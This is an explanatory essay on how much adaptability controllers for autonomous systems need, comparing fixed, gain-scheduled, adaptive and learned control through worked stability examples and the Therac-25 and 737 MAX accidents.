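# How much adaptability an autonomous system needs: fixed, adaptive and learned control

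## What a controller is and how much it can change

A controller is a mechanism or program that reads measurements of a machine and sets the machine's inputs to keep a quantity such as speed, temperature or altitude near a desired value. Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a motor or a lift car. An autonomous system is a plant whose controller runs it without continuous commands from a person.

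Controllers differ in how much they can change once they are in service, from levers and weights that stay as the builder set them to programs that keep altering their own numerical settings, or even their own code, as they run. Control engineers have studied since the 1950s how much of this freedom a system needs and how much it reduces safety. The question matters more now that engineers also train controllers on data instead of designing every part by hand.

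### The centrifugal governor

A centrifugal governor holds a steam engine near a constant speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; when it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Millers used the device on windmills before James Watt adapted it to the steam engine in the late 1780s. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* lecture slides.

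The engine is the plant, the balls are the sensor and the valve is the actuator (the part that acts on the plant). The path from the measured speed back to the steam supply is called feedback. A disturbance is anything outside the controller that pushes the speed away from its desired value, such as a fall in boiler pressure or an extra loom on the drive shaft. The governor responds to a disturbance's effect on the speed rather than measuring its cause, so it can correct for disturbances that nobody listed in advance, as long as they are small enough for the valve to offset.

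How strongly it responds depends on the gain. Lund University's *Feedback* (2019), a lecture on the steam engine, models the governor with a single rule:

driving torque = K × (desired speed − actual speed)

If the governor's gain is K and friction in the engine is D, an extra load L lowers the steady speed by L/(D + K). With D and L both equal to 1, the speed falls by 1 without a governor (K = 0), by 0.5 when K is 1, and by 0.2 when K is 4. A higher gain shrinks the error but never removes it, because the valve stays further open only while some error remains.

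In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell distinguished devices of this kind, which he called moderators, from true governors. In a true governor, the speed error drives a second mechanism that keeps increasing the resistance while the engine runs too fast and keeps reducing it while the engine runs too slowly. The speed then returns exactly to normal. Engineers now call this integral action because the correction depends on the accumulated error. The James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015) points out that Watt's device is a moderator by Maxwell's definition.

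Maxwell's larger contribution was a test for stability. He wrote down the equations of motion for the engine and governor together and worked out what happens to a small disturbance. It can die away or grow, either smoothly or in oscillations, depending on the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients come from the masses, the friction and the strength of the governing action. The motion is stable only if every root has a negative real part.

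The test explained a fault seen in practice. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable regulating power. Increasing that power made the regulation faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. To stop this, Maxwell proposed adding damping by hanging one of the governor's weights in a viscous liquid. He could not find the complete conditions for polynomials above the third degree; Edward Routh and Adolf Hurwitz later found the general test independently.

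In an example from the Lund University lecture, a plant with its controller attached has the polynomial s³ + 3s² + 2s + K, where K is the controller's gain. The system is stable while K is below 6, but at K = 7 its oscillations grow without limit. The limit of 6 is the product of the coefficients 3 and 2, which both come from the plant. If the plant changes, a previously safe gain may become unsafe, which is a reason to let a controller retune itself. The risk is that a controller that retunes itself can also move its gain past the limit without human intervention.

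### Reacting, retuning and restructuring

People often use "adaptive" for any machine that responds to its surroundings. The governor's rule helps distinguish three kinds of response. When the load rises, the actual speed falls and the torque on the left-hand side increases, which means the controller has reacted to a disturbance. If K goes from 1 to 4, a parameter has changed. If someone replaces the formula, for example by adding an integral term, the structure has changed.

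A thermostat only reacts to disturbances, and its rule doesn't change. The University of Illinois lists people opening doors, changes in the weather and guests arriving as examples of disturbances, and the thermostat uses the same rule to hold the house at the set temperature through all of them. A controller with integral action also has a fixed rule, though it can seem to adapt because it stores a running total of past errors that keeps changing. That total is part of the reaction, and the weight the controller gives it stays constant.

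*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a system as adaptive only if it uses active feedback on its performance. Such a system compares its results with a goal and adjusts its parameters until the results improve. A program that looks up its parameters in a table according to airspeed is not adaptive by this definition, because its designers worked out every entry beforehand.

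### Degrees of adaptability

The table sets out seven kinds of controller that recur in the engineering literature.

| Kind | Example | What changes after release | When | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical device | Watt's governor | No parameter, apart from wear | Only when a mechanic adjusts it | The builder or mechanic |
| Fixed software | Oven temperature program | No parameter | Only with a new version | The engineers |
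| Gain scheduling | Flight control with stored gains | Which stored set of gains is in use | When a measured condition changes | A table made before release |
| Adaptive controller | Autopilot that retunes its gains | The values of chosen parameters | During operation | A designed update rule and the measured error |
| Frozen learned controller | Neural network trained in simulation | No parameter | Only with a new version | Training before release |
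| Controller that learns in operation | Neural network that goes on training in flight | The network's weights | Continuously or at intervals | A learning algorithm and data from service |
| Self-modifying system | Program that rewrites itself at run time | Structure and code as well as parameters | During operation | The program's own code |

Fixed software handles much of ordinary control. The PID controller is by far the most widely used controller that works without a model of the plant, according to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022). Its command is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains, and in the fixed version they do not change after that.

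Gain scheduling keeps such a controller and gives it several sets of gains. Stephen Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, describes the procedure for aircraft: engineers design a conventional controller, then calculate and store a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations. In flight, the computer selects a set based on airspeed, altitude and configuration. The controller is fixed at any one condition, so engineers can test each set separately in simulation and in flight. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) notes that the control law of the F-35 fighter uses scheduled models of this sort.

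Authors disagree about whether gain scheduling counts as adaptive control. Jacklin counts it as a partial form, and Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, call it "open-loop adaptive control", meaning that the schedule changes the gains but nothing checks whether the change helped. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it. Their usage is more helpful for questions of safety because it separates controllers for which an engineer could inspect every parameter set before release from controllers that can arrive at values nobody has examined. Scheduling is enough when the plant changes in a known, predictable way. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* gives the speed of a paper machine as an example.

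An adaptive controller closes the loop that a schedule leaves open. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a definition of 1957, on which an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The motive came from aircraft, which fly through such a wide range of conditions that constant gains would have confined them to a small part of it. An early update rule, which engineers came to call the MIT rule, reads:

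dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter to adjust, e is the difference between the plant's output and the output of a reference, and ∂e/∂θ is how much e would change if θ rose slightly. The constant k sets how fast θ adapts. If the output is too high and a larger θ would push it higher, both factors are positive, so the rule lowers θ. The rule works as an outer loop around an ordinary feedback controller and doesn't change that controller's form. The designers still choose which parameters can change and by what formula, but the values now depend on what happens in operation. Researchers have flown a later member of the family, L1 adaptive control, on NASA's AirSTAR test aircraft.

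The designers of a learned controller choose a general form for the relation between measurements and commands, typically a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs fit the training data or earn a high score in simulation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an aircraft fuel gauge that was trained this way and then frozen, although it estimates a quantity and controls nothing. The shape of the tanks and the behaviour of the sensors rule out a simple formula for the fuel level, so the conventional solution is a very large table of values from a detailed simulation. Two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained a neural network on data from the same simulation instead. They checked it against separate data, verified that its response stayed within bounds between the training points, and then fixed the weights. The network needed far less computing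 power than the table. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that using it in flight raises much the same concerns as using a conventional program, provided that someone has thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour.

If training continues after release, the system's response to a given measurement may be different next month, and predicting it requires knowing what the system has learned in the meantime. Aviation regulators also treat systems that have finished learning differently from those that are still learning. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system fully adaptive if it changes continuously in service and partially adaptive if it changes only at intervals. Jacklin sketches one arrangement in which a learning algorithm computes corrections in flight and adds them to the flight controller's commands.

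The border between learned and adaptive control is not sharp. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that the gradient method behind the MIT rule resembles the one early pattern-recognition researchers used to adjust their weights. The practical difference is that an engineer can usually say what a gain does and what range of values is sensible, but often cannot do so for a single weight in a network.

Self-modifying systems go further and alter the program itself. Computer scientists call it reflection when a running program observes and modifies its own structure and behaviour. For example, a distributed computing system may copy a service in heavy demand onto additional machines. AI agents that rewrite their own code are also self-modifying systems.

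The seven kinds of controller cannot be strictly ranked. A frozen learned controller changes less in service than an adaptive one, but its designers may understand it less well. How a controller got its rule and how much that rule can still change are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Authority, operating domain and bounded failure

The limits that designers place on a controller include its authority and its operating domain. Authority is the range of action a component may command. If a learned component can add at most two degrees to the movement of an aircraft's elevator, those two degrees are its authority, whatever it outputs. The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system has to work. Maxwell already specified one for his governors, which would restore the normal speed only "within the working limits of the machine".

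A bounded failure is one with a justified upper limit on either its probability or its consequence. The makers of an oven might justify a limit on probability by showing that its control program will overheat the oven less than once in ten million hours. To limit the consequence, they might fit a thermal fuse that cuts the power at a given temperature, whatever the program does. El Mabsout writes a requirement for an oven that also limits the consequence. Whenever the temperature goes above 400 °F, it must fall below that within one second and stay below it for at least ten seconds, which restricts the time that the components spend at a dangerous heat.

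To limit the probability of a failure, one has to know how the program behaves and which conditions it will meet, whereas to limit the consequence, one has to know the fuse and the oven but may know very little about the program. A fuse can also fail, so a limit on consequence usually still depends on the probability of failure in a much simpler part. Limited authority helps to bound the consequence only if the rest of the system can tolerate a wrong command for as long as the command lasts. Moving the elevator two degrees in the wrong direction may be harmless at cruising height but fatal just above the runway.

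### The design question

For a given plant, operating domain and level of tolerable harm, designers must decide how much of the controller may come from data and how much may change after release. Engineers give four main answers. Many would use the simplest controller that meets the demand, and Jacklin reports that staying with a conventional design is generally considered good practice if it performs acceptably. Advocates of adaptive control reply that no schedule can list every form of damage, wear or weather, so the controller must be able to retune itself in operation. Others would have an algorithm learn the controller from data or in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and freeze it before anyone depends on it. Some would accept a learned controller in service only if a simple, verified component monitors it and can take over.

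## The case for the simplest design that meets the demand

Many control engineers would add adaptability only where a simpler design has failed. Jacklin, who worked on flight software certification at NASA, favored keeping a conventional design that performs acceptably because engineers have proven ways to determine how a fixed controller will respond and whether it is stable. In 2008 he judged the equivalent techniques for adaptive systems to be in their infancy.

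Under this rule, a fixed design only has to perform acceptably. If an autopilot must hold altitude to within 50 feet and a fixed controller holds it to within 30, the fact that an adaptive controller could hold it to within 10 doesn't count in its favor. Its designers would still have to show that no change it might make to its own gains could endanger the aircraft. The rule allows adaptive control where no fixed design is good enough, but whoever proposes it has to show that this is the case.

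### What engineers gain from a controller that stays the same

Engineers can analyse a fixed controller's behaviour before anyone depends on it. Rushby outlines this process for aircraft in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International. Engineers write a mathematical model of the aircraft, design the controller for that model and verify that errors die away smoothly. Dents, paint, dirt and loading make every real aircraft differ from its model, so they also calculate how much mismatch the design can tolerate. The gain margin, for instance, is the factor by which the gain could rise before the system became unstable. Jacklin points out that such margins lose their meaning when a controller changes its gains in flight, because the system is never constant.

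The possible failures of a fixed controller are also easier to list. An engineer can consider what would happen if each sensor, actuator or parameter were faulty. An adaptive controller adds the adjustment mechanism to the list, and that mechanism can cause harm even when everything else is working. Jacklin warns that software able to rescue a damaged aircraft by rapid adjustment could also make a healthy one unflyable if it malfunctioned. Rushby adds that the controller and the adjustment mechanism share one task and may interfere with each other.

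Test results also remain valid for longer when the controller's parameters are fixed. A test flown this year is still evidence about the same controller next year, provided the plant has not changed much either. Every parameter that can change in service adds to the combinations engineers have to cover. Testing every combination of three parameters with five values each takes 125 simulation runs, and ten parameters take nearly ten million.

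After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded measurements back into a fixed controller and check whether it produces the same commands. If the controller learns in operation, they also need to know what its parameters were at the time. Responsibility is arguably clearer with a fixed controller too, because somebody chose each gain before release, and a reviewer can ask who it was and on what evidence. When an update rule sets the gain, its designers are responsible for the rule, but nobody chose the value in use when the accident happened.

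Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence that developers were expected to provide under DO-178B, the aviation software guideline of the time. He judged only six harder to provide for adaptive software, and these mostly concerned requirements, verification plans and test cases. Tracing the design back to its requirements was not among the six, and he thought listing the failure modes was harder only to the extent that the software was more complex. By his assessment, the main reason to prefer fixed controllers is that they are easier to analyse and test.

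A neural network with frozen weights does not change in service, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that engineers cannot inspect the inside of a large network for errors or for gaps in what it has learned. Established software safeguards also fit poorly with components that nobody built from a specification. People who hold the conservative view therefore usually want a controller that is simple as well as fixed.

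### How much variation one gain can absorb

A controller with constant parameters can cope with a good deal of change in the plant, as a small calculation shows. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its desired value, and x′ the rate at which x changes. The plant follows the equation

x′ = ax + u

where u is the action on the plant and a describes what the plant does when left alone. If a is 1, a deviation grows about 2.7 times larger every second. If a is negative, the deviation dies away without help. The controller commands u = −kx, a proportional rule like the governor's, with k as the gain.

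If the command took effect at once, any k greater than a would keep the system stable. Real actuators take time, so suppose that the command passes through two of them in series, such as a hydraulic valve and the surface that it moves. Each has a lag of 0.1 seconds, which means that it covers about 63% of the remaining distance to its commanded position in that time. The system's stability then depends on the roots of

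(s − a)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0

Multiplying this out and scaling it by 100 gives

s³ + (20 − a)s² + (100 − 20a)s + 100(k − a) = 0

Every root of a cubic s³ + As² + Bs + C has a negative real part exactly when A, B and C are all positive and A × B is greater than C (Routh's test). With a = 1, A is 19, B is 80 and C is 100(k − 1). C is positive only if k is greater than 1, and A × B, which is 1,520, is greater than C only if k is less than 16.2. The loop is therefore stable for any gain k between 1 and 16.2.

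If the gain is fixed at 5 and the plant varies, A becomes 20 − a, B becomes 20(5 − a) and C becomes 100(5 − a). B and C are positive only if a is less than 5. A × B is then also greater than C, since that only requires a to be less than 15. The single gain k = 5 therefore stabilises every plant with a below 5, from ones that settle quickly by themselves to ones whose deviations would otherwise grow more than fiftyfold in a second. Like the governor, the controller responds only to the deviation and does not identify which of these plants it is attached to.

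Stability is only a minimum, however. The table gives the response with k = 5 for four different plants.

| Value of a | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Steady error under a constant load of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 s | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.57 s | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.3 s | 1 |
| 4.9 | 22 s | 10 |

At a = 4.9 the system is stable but too sluggish for most uses. Retuning the controller's gain, k, would achieve little in this example. No value of k works once a reaches 5, because the coefficient 100 − 20a does not depend on k and is then zero or negative. Below 5, retuning for faster recovery increases the steady error. At a = 4, a gain of about 4.07 gives the fastest recovery, cutting the time from 2.3 to 1.5 seconds, but it raises the steady error from 1 to about 15. Faster actuators or a different control rule would help more.

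A fixed gain also tolerates some changes better than others. If wear tripled both lags to 0.3 seconds, the upper limit on k for a = 1 would fall from 16.2 to about 3.3, and k = 5 would produce growing oscillations. Engineers who rely on a fixed gain need to know which properties of the plant will vary, and by how much.

### Gain scheduling and where it ends

Sometimes no single gain works across the whole range. The force from an aircraft's control surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so at 4.5 times the speed, the same movement produces about 20 times the force. We can add this to the example by replacing u with bu, where b is the actuator's effectiveness. With a = 1, the product bk must then stay between 1 and 16.2. If b ranges from 1 to 20, no constant k satisfies both limits.

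Two stored gains can cover values of b from 1 to 20. Below b = 5 the controller uses k = 3, which keeps bk between 3 and 15, and from b = 5 upwards it uses k = 0.6, which keeps bk between 3 and 12. Engineers can check both gains with Routh's test before release. This extension of fixed control is called gain scheduling, and Jacklin writes that a fine enough grid of gains can handle virtually any set of flight conditions defined in advance.

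Testing a gain-scheduled controller takes more work as its table of gains grows. Rushby reports that aircraft often have as many as 30 gain schedules, that engineers must certify each one, and that the controller must also move smoothly between them. Stability at each fixed condition does not guarantee stability during a change from one to another. Compared with an adaptive controller, a large table saves less test effort than a single gain does.

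Scheduling also depends on a measurement. Suppose the airspeed sensor in the example reads low when b is 20. The controller selects k = 3, so bk is 60, nearly four times the stability limit. Both rows of the table are still correct, but the controller is using the wrong one. If the relevant condition cannot be sensed, as with ice on part of a wing that has no ice detector, engineers have no measurement for selecting a row.

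Scheduling is also limited to the conditions engineers list in advance. Jacklin considers it unsuitable for recovery from upsets, failed control surfaces and structural damage, because these can occur in infinitely many degrees and combinations. An engineer can plan for the loss of one whole elevator, but no table is likely to include a jammed elevator with part of its surface missing and a dent in the wing beside it.

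Rushby accepts that engineers can hardly list such damage, but he does not think this is enough to justify adaptive control. Certifying an adaptive controller for damaged aircraft also requires assumptions about the damage, and he thinks useful ones are almost impossible to state. Advocates of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 at Sioux City, whose crew lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines, and the 737 near Pittsburgh, whose rudder moved to its limit and stayed there. In both cases Rushby would rather have a better aircraft. This is sound advice for future aircraft, if their designers can work out what to improve, but it does not help a crew already flying with a kind of damage that nobody predicted.

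### Removing the need for control

Rushby's preference for a better aircraft has a close parallel in chemical engineering, where it is called inherently safer design. Chemical Engineering Progress (2012) traces the idea to "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British chemical company ICI. Kletz writes in *Inherently Safer Plants* that designers usually identify a hazard and add protective equipment to control it. In an inherently safer design, they try to avoid the hazard by using less of a dangerous material, using it under milder conditions, replacing it with a safer one or eliminating the operation.

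Some of the examples replace a controller with a physical limit. Water companies can use sulphuric acid to control the acidity of drinking water, but a faulty dosing system can add too much. Kletz points out that carbon dioxide also works and cannot overdose the water, because any excess does not dissolve.

An article in Nuclear Engineering International describes a larger change, in the manufacture of nitroglycerine. The old process used stirred pots that held about a tonne of material, and the operators watching the temperature sat on one-legged stools to keep from falling asleep. The article suggests that most engineers would have surrounded the pot with sensors and automatic valves. The nitroglycerine engineers instead asked why the pot held so much. They found that the mixing was slow, not the reaction, and designed a small reactor that holds about a kilogramme. Acid flowing through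 the reactor sucks in the glycerine, so if the acid slows down, the glycerine does too, without a controller to keep the two in proportion.

In the earlier equation, this approach lowers *a* before anyone chooses *k*. The article ranks the options by preference: remove the hazard, then add passive protection such as fire insulation, then active protection such as an automatic water spray, and rely on procedures only as a last resort. It argues against adding protective equipment too freely. Automatic equipment may remove the dependence on an operator, but the plant then depends on the people who design, install, test and maintain the equipment, and they make mistakes too.

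Kletz similarly argued that unnecessary equipment gives people more opportunities for error and adds parts that can fail or corrode. He called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". One of his favoured inventions, a compact rotating distillation unit, has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a similar case about software. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she blames "gratuitous complexity" and poor development and maintenance for making recent systems less trustworthy. She objects to complexity that the task does not require, but praises the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was advanced and complex for its time and had very few errors in flight. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she applies the same thinking to the command of nuclear weapons, and credits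 conservative techniques and the avoidance of software in critical functions with helping to prevent a catastrophe.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, says the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has the best record of any safety programme. Its managers may justify a decision only with facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, not with predicted probabilities. The Navy was losing a submarine about every three years before it created the programme in 1963, and Leveson reports no loss of a SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. Since SUBSAFE governs how engineers justify a design, its record supports strict standards of evidence more directly than it supports fixed controllers.

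### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, had conventional software that did not learn or adapt, yet it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine had two modes, electrons for shallow tissue and X-rays for deeper tissue. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, explains that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode, because a metal cone in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the cone or the electron equipment into place. If the machine fired at the high current while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

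Manufacturers of radiation therapy machines traditionally used electromechanical interlocks, which physically stop the beam unless the equipment is in the correct position, whatever the computer commands. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it decided not to duplicate all of them and used software for much of their work, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

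In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose much lower than the one prescribed. She was used to such interruptions and pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months later, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

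AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault, which occurred only when the operator acted within a very narrow time window. Fixed software is easier to trace in principle, but that helped little because the design was complicated and kept few records of its operation. Responsibility was also unclear. One person had written the software over several years, and in a lawsuit none of the AECL employees who testified could describe that person's education or experience.

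The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. The software also had a reassuring record. *Medical Devices* reports that it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

The older Therac-20's software contained the same error that was involved in the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it is unusually direct evidence for a mechanical safeguard. After the accidents, AECL added a hardware shutdown to the Therac-25 that worked independently of the software. It later fitted interlocks for beam scanning and energy selection, because inspecting the code could not give enough confidence in those two functions.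 An official of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that he could not be certain that every dangerous software problem had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a different weakness. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the nose behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the measured angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

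The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The program followed its fixed rule each time. Each activation could move the stabiliser by no more than about 2.5 degrees, but the program could activate again after the pilots had corrected the movement, so the limit did not apply to the total. Boeing's revised version also follows fixed rules. It compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

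### How far the defence succeeds

Defenders of simple design can reply that neither system followed their advice. *Medical Devices* describes the Therac-25's software as unnecessarily complex for such a critical task, and so hard to test that standard methods would probably have missed the known errors. AECL had also removed some of the simplest safeguards. MCAS had simple logic, but a single faulty sensor could make it act dangerously. Leveson and Turner warned in 1993 that a dangerous system in which one failure can lead to an accident violates basic engineering principles.

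This reply holds only if engineers can judge whether a design is simple before they know whether it is safe. Before the first accident, they could have asked of either system whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and whether anything independent of that failure would stop it. Honest answers would have counted against both designs.

For the Therac-25, the defence largely succeeds, because the Therac-20 had the recommended safeguard and it worked. The defence is less convincing for the 737 MAX. MCAS was fixed and easy to analyse, but its designers still wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within a few seconds. Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not from errors in the code. A fixed controller makes a flawed requirement easier to find, but only if someone looks for it.

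These failures are not evidence for learning or adaptation either. An adaptive controller that relied on the same false angle of attack could have adjusted itself to a situation that did not exist. It would also have needed correct requirements, which Jacklin found harder to write for adaptive controllers because engineers may know them only in general terms.

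## The case for adapting in operation

Advocates of adaptive control doubt that any schedule can cover everything a plant may go through. They can begin their case with a theorem about how many different responses a regulator needs.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response available to the regulator, and each cell is the outcome. Suppose the wind pushes a boat off course by 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees, and the helmsman can correct by either 1 or 3 degrees.

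| Push from the wind | Error after correcting by 1° | Error after correcting by 3° |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0° | −2° |
| 2° | 1° | −1° |
| 3° | 2° | 0° |
| 4° | 3° | 1° |

No outcome appears twice in the same column, which is the condition for Ashby's law. With r disturbances and c responses, the outcomes must then take at least r/c different values, whatever the regulator does. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". The limit holds because a given response leads to a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so c responses can bring no more than c disturbances to the same outcome. In the example r/c is 2, and the helmsman can reach that minimum by always finishing either on course or 1 degree off. To finish on course every time, he needs four different corrections.

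The law concerns how many responses a regulator has available, not when they are supplied, so it cannot show that a controller must adapt in operation. A fixed rule that corrects by the measured error contains all four corrections before the boat leaves harbour, and engineers also fill a table of stored gains before release. If the condition fails, the regulator may need less variety than r/c. For example, a deep keel that cancels any push below 3 degrees makes the first two rows identical without any action by the helmsman.

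### Damage that engineers cannot list

Advocates who argue from Ashby's law to adaptive control must also claim that nobody can build in enough variety beforehand. Aircraft damage, which Jacklin thought too varied for gain scheduling, is a common example. If an aircraft has ten movable control surfaces, and each can suffer nine distinguishable degrees of damage, there are 87,480 ways to damage exactly three of them. A gain schedule that covered these cases at 30 flight conditions would need about 2.6 million rows.

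Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, point out that unforeseen faults can lead to loss of control in flight, a leading cause of accidents in commercial aviation. They argue that a conventional controller is least dependable after a failure, when the crew needs it most, because the failure undermines confidence in the model behind it.

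An adaptive controller doesn't have to identify the damage, because it adjusts to the resulting change in the plant's coefficients. A dented wing, a lost panel and a shifted load may all change the same few coefficients, such as the a in the plant x′ = ax + u.

Using a fixed gain doesn't require identifying the cause of a change either, so a long list of possible causes is not enough to justify adaptation. Adaptation becomes necessary when the coefficients can vary more widely than any single gain can tolerate and no onboard measurement can show which stored gain to use. Even then, retuning cannot restore control power lost to damage.

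### A controller that finds its own gain

The simplest adaptive law shows what the method can offer. Suppose the plant is x′ = ax + u and nobody knows a. The controller is

u = −Kx, with K′ = gx²

where g is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. K rises as long as there is a deviation and stops when the deviation has gone. Substituting u into the plant gives x′ = (a − K)x, so x starts to shrink as soon as K exceeds a.

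To prove that this always works, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot increase as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Choose any number k* greater than a, and let

V = x²/2 + (K − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V′ = (a − K)x² + (K − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The terms in K cancel, and what remains is never positive, so V cannot grow and both x and K stay bounded. Because K never falls, it must settle at some value. V cannot drop below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. Since x cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must approach zero. k* appears only in the proof, and the controller needs neither k* nor a.

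The same equations give the final gain, because (K − a)² + gx² stays constant while K adapts. If g = 10, K starts at 0 and the initial deviation is 1, K settles at a + √(a² + 10), which is about 4.3 if a is 1 and about 9.1 if a is 4. Any fixed gain is too small to stabilize some plants, but under the assumptions of the proof the adaptive law stabilizes the plant for every value of a.

### How the gain escapes

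The ideal law assumes that commands take effect at once and that the sensor is perfect. With the two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each from the previous section, the plant with a = 1 is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2. For a = 4 the upper limit is 7.2, so the gain of 9.1 at which the ideal law would settle is too high.

The plant with a = 1 has more room, but K can only rise. Suppose the sensor adds a fast random error with a mean square of 0.01, so it is typically off by about 0.1. The update rule squares the measurement, so positive and negative errors both raise K. With g = 10, they raise it by about 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 every second. Starting from 5, K passes 16.2 after about 112 seconds, although nothing has happened to the plant. This estimate assumes the noise is too fast for the plant to follow. It also ignores the plant's own deviations, which would bring K to the limit sooner.

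A perfect sensor would only postpone the problem. In the ideal equations, each disturbance that moves x by 1 adds 10 to (K − a)². If K starts at 0, the 24th such disturbance takes K past the limit of 16.2. The oscillations then grow and raise K faster, which makes the loop even less stable.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed in the early 1980s that the more elaborate adaptive laws of the time had a similar weakness. In their best-known example, the designer assumes a plant with a single lag, 2/(s + 1), but the real plant also has a fast component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), of a kind engineers often leave out of models. The loop would stay stable however high the feedback gain if the plant had only the single lag, but the fast component makes it unstable at a gain of about 17.

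Rohrs's simulations exceeded the limit in two ways. In the first, the command signal contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the real plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections meant to reduce the error increased it, and the update rule raised the gain further. In the second, the command was constant, but a small periodic disturbance in the measured output slowly raised the gain until the system suddenly became unstable.

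The slow creep is possible because steady signals carry little information. If the plant is x′ = ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and x and u are constant, the controller can learn only that ax + bu = 0. Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, and the controller's estimates can drift among them without causing any visible error. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough ways to determine every parameter. With such a signal, the estimates converge and small disturbances cause only small errors. But adding a test signal to an airliner's controls can make the flight rough for passengers, and a signal at a badly chosen frequency can do the same harm as Rohrs's sine wave.

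### Repairs and what they cost

Control theorists responded with several modifications to the update rule. One of them, the dead zone, stops the update while the measured deviation is below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.3, three times the typical noise, reduces the drift from 0.1 to about 0.003 a second if the noise is normally distributed. K then takes about an hour to reach the limit instead of two minutes. The drift stops only if the noise never exceeds the threshold. The dead zone also prevents the controller from adapting to real deviations below 0.3.

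Leakage makes K fall slowly when nothing pushes it up:

K′ = gx² − σK

With σ = 0.02, the noise and the leak balance each other at K = 5. If the sensor noise later stopped completely, K would leak down to 1. In the ideal equations, a permanent deviation of about 0.045 would remain, because some error is needed to stop the gain from falling further.

Projection keeps K between limits that the designers choose in advance. If they know that a is 1, they could limit K to between 2 and 12. If a could be anywhere from 1 to 4, only gains between 4 and 7.2 stabilise every possible plant, and any fixed gain in that range would do so too. Adapting K within the range may improve performance, but it isn't needed for stability. If no single gain stabilises every possible plant, the limits have to include gains that don't stabilise some of them, and stability again depends on the update rule.

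In L1 adaptive control, a filter removes the fast components of the adaptive part's command. The estimates can then change quickly without producing commands too fast for the actuators to follow. But when the estimates change very quickly, the filtered controller behaves much like a fixed linear one, and researchers disagree about how much the adaptation itself contributes.

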